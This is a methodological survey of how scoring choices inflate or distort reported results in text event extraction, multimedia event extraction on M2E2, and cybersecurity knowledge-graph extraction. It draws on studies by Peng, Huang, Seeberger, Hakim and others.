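PAIE is about two points ahead of CLEVE on two versions and eight points behind on the third. The ranking of Text2Event and DMBERT reverses in the same way. The eight-point deficit is much larger than the variation between CLEVE's training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the two-point leads are not.

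The reversal has two likely causes. CLEVE and DMBERT choose from a list of phrases whose boundaries are already fixed, while PAIE and Text2Event have to find the boundaries themselves, which is harder when the answer is a full phrase than when it is one word. Each model also kept the settings its developers had chosen for their own version of the data, which was ACE-Full for CLEVE and DMBERT and ACE-DYGIE for PAIE and Text2Event. The experiment did not test the two explanations separately.

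### One mistake, counted two ways

Even on identical data, a classifier and a span predictor can lose different amounts of score for the same mistake. Suppose both systems label "as Chief Executive of" as Musk's position, when the gold annotation is "Chief Executive". The span predictor outputs the four words as one span, which counts as one false positive and misses the gold argument.

A classifier cannot output this phrase because its list does not include it. If the list contains "as", "Chief Executive" and "of", the classifier makes the same mistake by giving all three the role Position. Peng and colleagues count this as one true positive and two false positives. For this one argument, the classifier's F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.50 and the span predictor's is 0.

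Models that label every word can also be penalized more for the same mistake. A classifier that gives "Elon Musk" the wrong role makes one error, but a word-by-word model can mislabel "Elon" and "Musk" separately and make two.

Free output also raises questions that a classifier never does. A span predictor may give "Elon Musk" two roles at once. A model that writes text may answer "Twitter" when the word occurs twice in the sentence. Every scoring program settles such cases somehow, and papers rarely explain how. Peng and colleagues propose fixed rules, which they built into a public toolkit called OmniEvent:

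- A prediction counts only if its boundaries are exactly those of a candidate on the classifier's list. The program discards all other predictions, including "as Chief Executive of".
- If a system gives one span several labels, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence, or the earliest one if the system reports no confidence.
- If a system gives no positions, the program assigns its answers to the matching words in order of appearance.

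A system's F1 is higher if the scoring program discards predictions that match no candidate than if it counts them as errors. Suppose there are 100 gold arguments and a system predicts 100, of which 60 are right and 20 match no candidate. Its F1 is 120 / (100 + 100) = 0.60 if those 20 count as errors and 120 / (80 + 100) ≈ 0.67 if the program discards them. On ACE-Full, the rules raised PAIE's precision on arguments by 21.9 points and its F1 by 8.4. EEQA's precision rose by 19.3 points, but its recall fell by 15.3 and its F1 by 6.9. On ACE-OneIE, F1 changed less, by between −2.6 and +2.3 points.

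The rules make the scoring consistent but not neutral. In the example, the classifier still has two false positives, while the span predictor now has none. Peng and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that software builds the candidate lists, so a real application could discard the same predictions. This is true only if the application has such a list. In datasets like ACE 2005, many of the candidates are entities and times that human annotators marked, and new text has no such annotations. When a model needed gold entities, Huang and colleagues trained another model to predict entities and supplied its output instead.

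### Triggers supplied in advance

A growing number of papers study only the second stage. Of these, 95.45% score their systems only on gold triggers, so the system always knows where the event is and what type it has. In pipeline evaluation, the system has to work with triggers that another model predicted. Peng and colleagues scored the same models both ways on ACE-OneIE:

| | Argument F1, gold triggers | Argument F1, predicted triggers | F1 of the predicted triggers |
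|---|---|---|---|
| PAIE (with CLEVE's triggers) | 73.2 | 56.7 | 75.0 |
| CLEVE | 69.6 | 54.7 | 75.0 |
| DMBERT | 67.2 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| BERT+CRF | 64.3 | 47.1 | 69.2 |
| EEQA | 63.9 | 45.0 | 69.1 |
| DMCNN | 51.6 | 35.2 | 62.8 |
| BiLSTM+CRF | 45.3 | 34.9 | 72.4 |

PAIE loses 16.5 points. DMBERT's lead over BERT+CRF shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.1, far less than the variation between runs. The two models' trigger scores are nearly the same, but they make different mistakes. DMBERT found more of the gold triggers (75.4% against 69.2%), but only 64.4% of the triggers it predicted were right, compared with 69.6% for BERT+CRF. False triggers can lead to false arguments, and in the pipeline DMBERT's argument precision was 41.5, compared with 48.9 for BERT+CRF. DMBERT's higher recall only just made up for this. On ACE-Full, DMBERT kept a clear lead, although it shrank from 8.6 points to 6.2.

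#### Why missed triggers cap recall

If a detector misses a trigger, the next stage never extracts that event's arguments. CLEVE found 78.0% of the gold triggers in ACE-OneIE. If the missed events have as many arguments on average as the others, 22% of the gold arguments belong to events that CLEVE does not pass to PAIE. PAIE's recall then cannot exceed 0.78, and even with perfect precision its F1 cannot exceed 2 × 1 × 0.78 / 1.78 ≈ 0.88.

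Multiplying CLEVE's trigger scores by PAIE's F1 on gold triggers roughly predicts PAIE's results in the pipeline. If PAIE's precision and recall on correct triggers both equal that F1, 73.2, then with CLEVE's trigger recall of 0.78, PAIE's pipeline recall should be about 0.78 × 73.2 = 57.1. Peng and colleagues measured 57.4. CLEVE's trigger precision was 72.3%, so PAIE's pipeline precision should be about 0.723 × 73.2 = 52.9. The measured precision was 56.1, perhaps because PAIE extracts fewer arguments from a false trigger than from a real one.

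Some early papers avoided the cap by leaving the arguments of missed triggers out of the gold annotations. Peng and colleagues noticed this when their copy of DMCNN scored 43.2 on arguments, while its developers had reported 53.5. Under the older rule, the same copy scored 53.9, so the gap came almost entirely from which gold arguments were counted.

#### The case for gold triggers

Researchers have good reasons to supply the correct (gold) triggers. An argument model given a strong detector's triggers will tend to beat an equally good one given a weak detector's, so comparing their scores is a poor test of the argument models themselves. Gold triggers remove this influence and spare researchers from building a detector. They also make differences easier to see. PAIE leads CLEVE by 3.6 points on gold triggers but by 2.0 when both use CLEVE's triggers, because the shared trigger errors limit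 both scores.

Comparing both scores also shows where a system's errors come from. On ACE-OneIE, PAIE loses 16.5 points because of CLEVE's trigger errors, and it would still be 26.8 points short of a perfect score if every trigger were correct.

However, testing on gold triggers doesn't measure how a model handles false ones. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pipeline scores as well, and OmniEvent includes predicted triggers so that everyone can use the same set. Newer work on language models makes a similar distinction. *Adaptive Schema-aware Event Extraction with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) first gives each model the correct event schema for each text, then reports separate end-to-end scores for systems that have to find the schema themselves.

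Supplying triggers misleads readers most when they compare scores from different settings. PAIE reports 72.7 for arguments using gold triggers on ACE-DYGIE, while CLEVE reports 61.1 using predicted triggers on ACE-Full. When both are evaluated on ACE-Full with CLEVE's triggers and the same scoring rules, PAIE scores lower than CLEVE.

### Fourteen models on sixteen datasets

Peng and colleagues tested their models on one dataset in one language. Huang and colleagues built TextEE, a benchmark that covers 16 English datasets, from news and Wikipedia to biomedicine and cybersecurity, and includes 14 models. They split the texts into words once and saved the positions, which their script loads for every later user to prevent differences in preprocessing. They also kept multi-word triggers, overlapping arguments and long texts, which some earlier work had filtered out.

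They also averaged results over five different divisions into training, development and test sets instead of using the usual single one. A single division can be lopsided. In one common preparation of ACE 2005, for example, the training set has 33 event types and the development set only 21.

Under these conditions, no model led across the datasets in event detection or in the whole task. AMR-IE had the highest end-to-end argument score on ACE 2005, 60.6, but the lowest on the biomedical dataset MLEE, 15.2, where TagPrime reached 65.2. Huang and colleagues suspect that some of the improvements in earlier papers came from the choice of dataset, split or preprocessing. Results were more consistent for argument extraction from gold triggers, where TagPrime and PAIE did best on most datasets.

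Their re-evaluation also exposed a gap in the usual matching rule, which counts an argument as correct if its position, its role and the type of its event are right. If a text describes two attacks, a system can attach the victim of one to the other and still get full credit. Huang and colleagues therefore added a stricter score that also requires the right trigger. On Genia2011, another biomedical dataset, the models OneIE and DyGIE++ scored almost the same under the usual rule, with 57.0 and 56.9. Under the stricter one, OneIE fell to 33.6 and DyGIE++ to 52.1. The usual rule also affects the arithmetic above, since it can sometimes credit an argument whose own trigger the system missed.

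### Language models under a common protocol

Huang and colleagues also tested five language models on 250 documents from each dataset. They put a few worked examples in the instructions but did not train the models on the task. Mixtral, the best of the five at event detection, averaged 14.6 on that task and reached 29.2 in argument extraction, while trained systems averaged 69.5 on both. Some of the errors were differences in wording. One model answered "respirators" where the gold annotation was "200,000 respirators", and a model that writes "Los Angeles" for "LA" gets no credit.

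Lu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Exact Match*, measured how much of the deficit comes from such cases. They scored the same outputs twice, once by exact match and once by asking a language model whether each answer was right in context. With gold triggers supplied, the argument scores were:

| | Exact match | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PAIE | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.9 | 77.9 |

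PAIE's lead shrinks from 52 points to 10. On 800 examples that exact matching could not settle, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human judges 78% to 87% of the time, depending on the subtask, compared with 29% to 72% for exact matching. GPT-4o was also the judge when Lu and colleagues re-scored the models, so it graded its own answers.

A narrower relaxation of exact matching needs no judge. In *CMNIE*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored trained systems and language models on the same 3,000 Chinese military news texts, using the metrics from TextEE. They also gave the language models a relaxed score, which accepts a span that contains the whole gold span and at most two extra tokens. On triggers, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 49.4 to 71.3 and GPT-5.1 from 39.4 to 58.2. The order of some models also changed. Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.7 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.9 under exact matching, but they scored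 50.5 and 48.0 under the relaxed rule.

Yu and colleagues remark that DeepSeek's relaxed score of 71.3 is close to the best trained system's exact score of 70.3. This mixes two matching rules, like comparing a Boundaries score with a Strict one. They do not report relaxed scores for the trained systems, which would be at least as high as their exact scores. Under exact matching, the best trained system led every untrained language model by at least 20.9 points on triggers and 19.5 on arguments.

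Human annotators also lose points under exact match. Yu and colleagues had ten people label the same 500 texts independently and scored them against one another. The average F1 was 87.4 for triggers and 74.6 for arguments.

A looser matching rule does not always change the ranking of models. *SciEvent* (2025), a benchmark of scientific texts, compares scoring by span overlap with scoring by exact match. Exact matching lowered every model's score for arguments but did not change the models' order.

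In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent language models on seven of TextEE's datasets, using one of its five splits. They report the average of six F1 scores, two for triggers and four for arguments. GPT-5.4 averaged 9.5 and GPT-5.4-mini 11.7, both with a few examples in their prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model that Adjali and colleagues trained for the task averaged 30.8.

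These figures are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 understands events. On PHEE, a set of medical case reports with only two event types, it scored 1.4 and the smaller version of the model scored 18.9. Such a large gap in the smaller model's favour probably reflects how well the answers matched the required format and span boundaries.

The table of results also omits the trained systems from TextEE, which makes 30.8 look stronger than it is. The detailed scores allow a rough comparison, although TextEE averages five splits and *EAGER* uses one. These are the F1 scores for triggers with the correct event type:

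| | Adjali and colleagues' model | OneIE in TextEE |
|---|---|---|
| CASIE (cybersecurity) | 17.2 | 70.6 |
| Genia2011 (biomedicine) | 39.2 | 72.1 |
| PHEE (medical case reports) | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| M2E2 (news) | 64.5 | 50.6 |

The new model is well ahead on M2E2, about level on PHEE, and more than 30 points behind on CASIE and Genia2011. Differences between splits could explain part of the lead on M2E2 but hardly the two large gaps.

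*DiCoRe* (2025) and *Extracting Events Like Code* (2025) draw 250 random test items from each dataset, as TextEE does, but this alone does not make their scores comparable. If each team draws its own sample, the items differ. For a score that is a simple proportion near one half, a sample of 250 has a standard error of about three points, so two teams could report results several points apart for the same model.

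Descriptions of the same metric also differ between papers. TextEE's argument identification score requires the right position and event type but ignores which trigger the argument belongs to. *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) cites TextEE for this metric but describes it as checking the argument's association with the predicted trigger, which is closer to the stricter score that Huang and colleagues introduced under a different name. Both papers' scores may well come from the same code, but readers cannot tell from the text alone.

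## Events in text and images: test sets reduced to the easy part

In *Cross-media Structured Common Space for Multimedia Event Extraction*, Li, Zareian and colleagues (2020) sampled 100 Voice of America news articles and found that 33% of the images showed a person or object that had a role in an event but was not mentioned in the text. They proposed multimedia event extraction, a task in which a system extracts events from an article's text and images together.

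Suppose an article says that police detained two people at a protest in Charlotte, and a photograph shows the arrest. From the text, a system should extract an arrest with the trigger "detain" and the place Charlotte. In the photograph, it should recognize an arrest and draw a bounding box (a rectangle) around each officer, each detained person and the handcuffs. Finally, it has to work out that the sentence and the photograph are about the same arrest and merge the two into one multimedia event.

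Li and colleagues also built M2E2, the benchmark that most later work uses. Their best system detected multimedia events with an F1 of 50.8. In 2026, *RMPL* (Jin, Luo and colleagues) reported 92.4. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers published between these two and found that many had made the test easier.

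### What M2E2 contains

M2E2 has 245 articles with 6,167 sentences and 1,014 images. Annotators marked 1,297 events in the text and 391 in the images, using eight event types and 15 argument roles. They linked 192 of the text events and 203 of the image events into 309 pairs, each counted as one multimedia event. The average article has about 25 sentences and 4 images, or about 100 possible sentence–image pairs, but only slightly more than one multimedia event.

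M2E2 has no training set, because annotating text and images together is expensive. Researchers train on ACE 2005 for text and on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with verbs, for images. A later dataset, SWiG, adds bounding boxes to imSitu. Neither source uses quite the same labels as M2E2, so every team has to decide how to map the labels.

A predicted event in an image is correct if it has the right type. A predicted argument must also have the right role and a bounding box whose overlap with the gold box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

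### Fifteen studies, six protocols

Seeberger and colleagues found 18 peer-reviewed studies that used M2E2. They set aside three, including Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking and Improving LVLMs on Event Extraction from Multimedia Documents*, because these relied on their own training and test splits or on new metrics. They read the other 15, along with the code where it was public, and sorted them into six setups:

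| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds development data to training | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Corrects triggers with test answers | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses a refined label mapping | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? |
| Removes test items without events | ? | ? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Links between text and image | ? | ? | predicted | predicted | predicted | gold |
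| Loose rule for arguments in text | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Loose rule for arguments in images | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Loose rule for multimedia events | ? | ? | yes | yes | yes | ? |

A question mark means that the studies leave the choice unstated. No two columns are the same, and papers nevertheless compare scores across them.

Seeberger and colleagues then defined a protocol, StrictEval, that answers "no" to every yes-or-no row and requires the system to predict the links. To measure the effect of each choice, they built a simple baseline with a separate model for each step. It uses BERT for text and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, for images. They started from the strict protocol, changed one choice at a time, and averaged three runs. These are the strict F1 scores and the changes from them:

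| | Events in text | Arguments in text | Events in images | Arguments in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict protocol | 38.4 | 21.9 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| Development data added to training | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Triggers corrected with test answers | +13.9 | +6.8 | | |
| Refined label mapping | | | +7.0 | +3.1 |
| Only items with events | +27.8 | +10.7 | +30.0 | +14.5 |
| Loose rule for arguments | | +6.4 | | +0.3 |

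Extra training data, the difference that readers are perhaps most likely to look for, matters least here.

### Corrections that use the test answers

The annotators of ACE 2005 and M2E2 did not always mark the same words as triggers, so a system trained on ACE 2005 predicts some triggers that count as errors on M2E2. Most published scores rely on a script that uses M2E2's gold annotations to adjust the predictions. For example, it deletes every event whose trigger is "deadly". Many papers do not make clear that they used the script.

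The baseline predicted 3,969 events in the text, and the script removed 1,636 false ones before scoring. Precision rose from 25.8 to 41.6, but recall fell from 75.3 to 70.4, so the script apparently removed some correct predictions too.

The script partly corrects for a difference in annotation guidelines, which has little to do with understanding events. A rule such as "do not count 'deadly'" would be legitimate if researchers had derived it from separate development articles, but M2E2 has none. The rules come from the test answers, so the score no longer measures how well the system would do on unannotated articles.

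### Mapping 504 verbs to eight event types

Each photograph in imSitu is labelled with one of 504 verbs, and researchers need a table that maps verbs to M2E2 event types. Li and colleagues describe a mapping of 98 verbs. Seeberger and colleagues count 67 in the original mapping and 73 in a refined version that some later studies use. The table determines which photographs a model is trained on as examples of an attack or an arrest, so a better table improves the training data.

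*Cross-modal Multi-task Learning for Multimedia Event Extraction*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, introduced X-MTL, which scored 71.7 on events in images. This was 13.2 points more than CAMEL, the system from *Training Multimedia Event Extraction With Generated Images and Captions* (2023). Cao and colleagues disclose that they refined the imSitu data to fit M2E2's schema, and that this alone raised their separately trained image model from 53.2 to 66.9. That gain of 13.7 points is about as large as X-MTL's lead over CAMEL. CAMEL might have gained as much from the same data, but the comparison used its published score.

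Refining a mapping is reasonable and, unlike the trigger script, does not change the predictions. The comparison is fair if every system trains with the same mapping.

### Removing items without events

Some studies test only on sentences and images that contain at least one event. This cuts the sentences from 6,167 to 1,086 and the images from 1,014 to 391. Others keep only the 192 sentences and 203 images that belong to a multimedia event.

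As with the removal of relation-free sentences, this discards false predictions but cannot change recall if the system's output stays the same. The baseline's results for multimedia events show how much this matters:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 6.2 | 22.4 | 9.7 |
| Filtered test set | 50.4 | 22.4 | 30.9 |

With 309 gold events, a recall of 22.4% means about 69 correct predictions. At a precision of 6.2%, the system made 69 / 0.062 ≈ 1,110 predictions, or about fifteen wrong predictions for every correct one. At a precision of 50.4%, it made 69 / 0.504 ≈ 137, or about one wrong prediction for every correct one. The system is no better at finding events or rejecting false ones in the second case.

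The 30.0-point gain for events in images also comes from the training data. Seeberger and colleagues restricted it to images with events, so the model learned to predict an event in every image. Recall on these events rose from 29.1 to 64.8, which filtering the test set cannot cause.

By a rough calculation, filtering the test set accounts for six or seven of the 30 points, and the changed training for the rest. The strict model found about 114 of the 391 events and made about 216 predictions, 88 of them on images without any event. Without those 88, its F1 would be 2 × 114 / (128 + 391) ≈ 0.44, compared with 0.37 on the full set.

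The changed training improves scores only on the filtered test set. For multimedia events, it raised the baseline's F1 from 30.9 to 53.4 on the filtered set but lowered it from 9.7 to 8.0 on the full one. Anyone who develops a system on the filtered set will therefore choose the version that does worse on whole articles.

The same happens with the method for linking text and images. The baseline links a text event to an image event if they have the same type and CLIP gives the sentence and image a similarity score above a threshold. Two alternatives, greedy and bipartite matching, make the candidates compete for partners and so produce fewer links. These are the F1 scores for multimedia events:

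| Linking method | Full test set | Filtered test set |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 9.7 | 30.9 |
| Greedy matching | 14.8 | 19.8 |
| Bipartite matching | 15.9 | 20.4 |

The threshold scores best on the filtered set and worst on the full one. It finds more of the true pairs but also accepts false ones, most of which filtering removes.

### Supplying the links

Papers also differ in what they count as a correct multimedia event. Li and colleagues counted an event as correct if either its trigger or its image matched the gold annotation, and they scored the linking separately. Several later studies also require the link to be correct. A third group of papers gives the system the gold links, so it receives a sentence and an image already known to show the same event.

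Linking text events to image events is hard because articles often report several events of the same type. When Li and colleagues linked every text event in an article to every image event of the same type, only 10.1% of the links were correct.

With gold links, the baseline's F1 for multimedia events rose from 9.7 to 33.9, almost entirely because precision improved. Recall rose only from 22.4 to 22.8 because it depends mainly on the two detectors. The system finds 75.3% of the events in text and 29.1% of those in images, so if the misses are independent, it will find both halves of a pair 0.753 × 0.291 ≈ 22% of the time, close to the measured recall. Better linking would therefore remove false events, but finding more true ones requires a better image detector.

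The highest published scores come from the version with given pairs. In *Multimedia Event Extraction with LLM Knowledge Editing*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the model a text–image pair that describes a specific event, and the model has to choose the event's type from a list. Their method, which switches off some connections in a model's image-processing layers, scored 87.4. Their table also includes copied scores from systems that had to find the events and link them, such as 57.5 for CAMEL. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model they had not adapted, scored 70.6, higher than any earlier system in the table.

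These scores also use a different average. Qwen2-VL-7B has a precision of 83.8 and a recall of 73.1, but its F1 of 70.6 is lower than both, which is possible only if the F1 is averaged over event types. Jin and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, confirm that it uses macro-F1 for events. The older scores in their table, such as CAMEL's, fit the ordinary F1 formula, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

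Results differed even under a shared protocol. Jin and colleagues measured 78.0 for the unadapted Qwen2-VL-7B, 7.4 points more than Yu and colleagues did. The unadapted InternVL3.5-8B reached 86.6, and the training method Jin and colleagues propose raised this by only 0.4 points. Their 92.4 came from a third model, which started at 80.5. They call the comparison with earlier systems a "high-level reference" because the models and training differ so much, but they do not mention that many of those systems did a harder task.

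### Loose matching

Some matching rules are looser than they appear. One ignores which trigger an argument in the text belongs to, as does the usual rule for text-only events that Huang and colleagues criticized, and raises scores by 6.4 points. Another ignores the trigger's position when scoring multimedia events and raises scores by up to 3.3 points.

The third lets several predicted boxes match the same gold box. If a detector draws one box around a man and another around his suit, and the system labels both as the arrested person, both count as correct. Seeberger and colleagues instead match each predicted box with at most one gold box, using a standard algorithm that finds the best overall assignment.

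This made almost no difference to the baseline (0.3 points), because its object detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object and the researchers had discarded uncertain detections. They then compared nine detector settings, supplying the gold events. A detector that recognizes 600 kinds of object, set to keep even very uncertain detections, had the highest F1 under the loose rule (42.7) but fell to sixth place under the one-to-one rule (18.8). The baseline's detector dropped only from 34.5 to 33.5 and moved from second place to first. A rule with a small average effect in one experiment can therefore still matter, since a system can be built, even unintentionally, to benefit from it.

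### Published systems under the strict protocol

Seeberger and colleagues re-ran several published systems under their original protocols and under StrictEval. One of them was SSGPF, from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Stepwise Schema-Guided Prompting Framework with Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning*. It adapts a multimodal language model and takes text–image pairs as given, and its developers describe M2E2 simply as 309 such pairs. The F1 scores for detecting multimedia events were:

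| | Published score | Re-run, original protocol | Re-run, strict protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-MTL | 66.2 | 65.6 | 8.8 |
| SSGPF | 65.7 | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| CAMEL | 57.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| Simple baseline | | | 9.7 |

X-MTL goes from first to last, behind a baseline that Seeberger and colleagues had deliberately kept simple, because its precision on images falls from 71.7 to 28.2. Its recall is 69.8 under both protocols. These scores imply that it predicted about 970 events on 1,014 images, nearly 600 of them on the 623 images that show no event. X-MTL predicts an event for almost every image, which does not lower its score if the test contains only images with events.

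The ranking under StrictEval is less certain than the drop in scores. The baseline's F1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs, so the order of X-MTL, the baseline and CAMEL could easily change. SSGPF is further ahead, but it was tested with its own trained model for pairing sentences and images, while the baseline used the similarity threshold. With bipartite matching, the baseline scores 15.9, slightly more than SSGPF. Much of the difference between these systems under StrictEval therefore comes from the linking method, which was not the main contribution of any of them.

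In the re-runs, CAMEL scored 9.2 points below its published result, which Seeberger and colleagues attribute to a missing step in training its image detector. They had to rebuild SSGPF from its description, and their version scored 14.1 on multimedia arguments, compared with the 36.0 its developers reported. Its strict argument score of 3.3 is therefore weak evidence about the original system. The drops in the table do not have this mismatch, because both columns of re-run scores come from the same researchers.

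### Whether the strict protocol is the right one

Using a filtered test set, like supplying gold triggers in text, is a legitimate way to evaluate one step. An editor who selects a photograph and its caption by hand only needs a system that names the event and its participants. Someone processing whole articles also needs to know how often the system reports events that are not there.

The full test set better reflects how a system performs on whole articles, but it is still easier than ordinary news. Li and colleagues chose their 245 articles from 108,693, preferring those with many events and many images, and balanced the event types regardless of how common they are. Most other articles presumably have fewer events, so a system that often reports events where there are none would have even lower precision on them.

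StrictEval may be too harsh in other respects. Seeberger and colleagues checked some of the errors by hand and suspect that differences between the ACE 2005 and M2E2 annotations contribute to the large number of false positives. Yu and colleagues noticed that M2E2 lacks some argument labels. Two groups annotated the data independently and agreed 81.2% of the time, before experts settled the differences. The protocol also requires the exact trigger, although Lu and colleagues found that exact matching rejects many answers that are right in meaning. This matters less for multimedia events, where ignoring the trigger's position adds only about three points.

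StrictEval also leaves in place an advantage that later systems have over the one by Li and colleagues. The baseline, CAMEL and X-MTL all find arguments in text by classifying entities that human annotators marked. Li and colleagues used these gold entities only for training and ran an entity recognizer on the test articles.

The strict scores come from systems built for easier protocols. X-MTL might do much better on full articles if its training data included images without events. Seeberger and colleagues say that their results rest on one dataset, a simple model and a few re-run systems, and that the size of each effect may differ for newer multimodal language models. They did not re-run Yu and colleagues' system, so its score of 87.4 has no strict counterpart. They stress that they are not accusing anyone of misconduct, since M2E2 came without a standard scoring script for multimedia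 events.

### Test articles in the training data

The 245 test articles belong to a larger Voice of America collection, and researchers often use its images and captions to teach a model which texts and images go together. X-MTL trains on 123,078 such pairs, and SSGPF uses them to train the model that matches sentences with images. Seeberger and colleagues found that some of the studies had included images and captions from the test articles in their training data, but they do not name the studies.

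The models did not see any gold events this way. But a model that has already seen a test photograph next to its caption may link the two more easily, and the strict scores depend most on that step. Seeberger and colleagues did not measure this effect, but one could do so by training the same system with and without the 245 articles. StrictEval rules out such exposure, and researchers can avoid it in future studies by deleting those articles from the collection before training.

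## Knowledge graphs from security reports: one set of predictions under many scoring rules

The multimedia studies differed in data, training and supplied answers as well as in how they counted a correct prediction. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) varied only the counting, by scoring systems' existing predictions under different rules.

The systems turn security companies' reports of who attacked whom, and with what software, into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike). APT29 is a hacking group, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for testing a network's defences that attackers also use. The triples form a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations that analysts can search. Papers usually compare the predicted triples with gold ones and report an F1 score.

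### Twelve publications, five usable rules

Hakim and Song looked for a definition of a correct prediction in the evaluation sections of twelve publications on systems and benchmarks for building knowledge graphs from security reports. Five gave a rule precise enough to reimplement, and no two of these rules were the same. Three named a kind of similarity but not the software that computes it or the threshold for a match. Hakim and Song found no criterion in the other four.

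One person classified the publications in a single pass, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. That person may also have missed rules that appear only in released code. This may have happened with *CTINexus* (2024), whose system many later papers use as a baseline. The paper counts a triple as correct if its three elements "semantically match" a gold triple, but it names no software or cut-off. An appendix by Hakim and Song mentions a public matcher for CTINexus, so the code apparently specifies how a match is decided.

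Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRID*, and Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *TACTIC-KG*, each scored CTINexus as a baseline for their own systems, as did Hakim and Song. These are the resulting F1 scores for CTINexus:

| Scored by | Language model inside CTINexus | Reports | Matching rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CTINexus* | GPT-4 | 11 | "semantically match" | 0.88 |
| Huang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 50 | a language model decides | 0.88 |
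| Bouchiha and Blanc | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11 | similarity of at least 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Hakim and Song | GPT-4o | 149 | overlapping words | 0.54 |

It would be surprising if CTINexus really worked much better with a small open model than with GPT-4o. The sets of reports overlap but are not identical, which may explain part of the gap in scores. Much of the rest probably comes from the scoring rules.

### A predicate and a scope

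Hakim and Song define a matching protocol as a pair, M = (μ, σ). The predicate μ takes a predicted triple and a gold triple and returns 1 if they count as equal and 0 otherwise. The scope σ sets which gold triples the program may compare with each prediction. The program then pairs predictions with gold triples, using each gold triple at most once, and counts the pairs as true positives.

Predicates differ along three axes:

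- *Name equality.* Two entity names may have to be identical, or it may be enough that one contains the other or that they share enough words. Some rules compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Others ask a model whether one text implies the other.
- *Relation equality.* The relations may have to be identical after conversion to a fixed list, or merely compatible, or the rule may ignore them.
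- *Argument order.* The rule may or may not accept a triple whose subject and object are swapped.

Suppose a system predicts (APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike) and the gold triple is (APT29, deployed, Cobalt Strike Beacon). Beacon is the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on the victim's computer, so an analyst would probably accept the prediction. Here is how some possible rules would score it:

| Rule | Names | Relations | Correct? |
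|---|---|---|---|
| Names and relations identical | differ | differ | no |
| One name may contain the other; relations identical | match | differ | no |
| As above, but a fixed list turns "deployed" into "uses" | match | match | yes |
| One name may contain the other; relation ignored | match | not checked | yes |

An embedding rule might compare the two triples as whole sentences. If their similarity were 0.65, the prediction would count as correct at a threshold of 0.6 and wrong at 0.7. If the system had predicted (Cobalt Strike, uses, APT29), only a rule that allows swapped arguments could count it as correct.

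Looser rules also accept wrong answers. A rule that accepts substrings would match "APT2" to "APT29", although they are different groups. *CTINexus* warns that embeddings can also place the hacking group Akira close to ".akira files", or one vulnerability number close to another that differs by a digit. The relaxed rule that Hakim and Song define accepts "related to" in place of any specific relation, so a system could use that label for every link without being penalized.

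The order in which predictions are matched can also change the score. Suppose prediction A could match either of two gold triples and prediction B only the first. If the program matches A to the first, B has no match. Hakim and Song found that their program processed triples in an order that varied between runs, which changed F1 by up to 0.0012 on identical input, so they fixed the order. Bouchiha and Blanc avoid the problem by computing the best overall pairing.

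### Matching within a report or across all of them

Suppose a system wrongly extracts (Emotet, communicates with, C2 server) from one report, and the gold annotations of a different report contain the same triple. The prediction is an error if the scoring program compares it only with gold triples from the same report, but it counts as correct if the program pools the predictions and gold triples from all reports before matching. Pooling triples is different from computing micro-F1, which adds up the counts after matching and can be used with either scope.

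Pooling raised the number of true positives by 6.4% for CTIForge, a system that Hakim and Song built for their study, and by 5.9% for CTINexus. In one run on 149 reports, CTIForge made 1,465 predictions, of which 781 matched the 1,824 gold triples, so its F1 was 2 × 781 / (1,465 + 1,824) ≈ 0.475. With 6.4% more true positives, its F1 would be about 0.505.

The two systems gain almost equally from pooling, so it hardly distorts a comparison in which both use it. Pooling matters when one paper uses it and another does not. Hakim and Song report that several public scoring programs pool, and that their own did until they audited it.

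### One output, scores from 0.16 to 0.70

Hakim and Song ran CTIForge on the 149 reports with GPT-4o and scored the stored output under seven rules. F1 was 0.158 when everything had to be identical and 0.699 when an embedding similarity of 0.60 was enough. For comparison, two GPT-4o runs of CTIForge through different providers differed by 0.016.

CTINexus scored between 0.242 and 0.734 across the seven scoring rules and beat CTIForge under every one. But a paper that compared CTIForge's highest score with CTINexus's lowest would make CTIForge look almost three times as good as CTINexus.

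Papers need to report the threshold as well as the kind of scoring rule, because the threshold can change the score substantially. Bouchiha and Blanc scored CTINexus twice with the same embedding software, and its F1 was 0.72 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.59 at 0.7. That difference is larger than the lead in their main comparison, where the best version of their own system scored 0.80 and CTINexus scored 0.72. The lead may still be real, since both systems were scored with the same rule.

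CTIKG, another system in the audit, had a published precision of 0.919. Hakim and Song measured 0.512 on CTIKG's own benchmark of 255 sentences, using a rule that ignores relations and accepts overlapping names. They attribute the whole drop to a more lenient rule in the original paper, but that is a guess, because their audit found no stated criterion for CTIKG.

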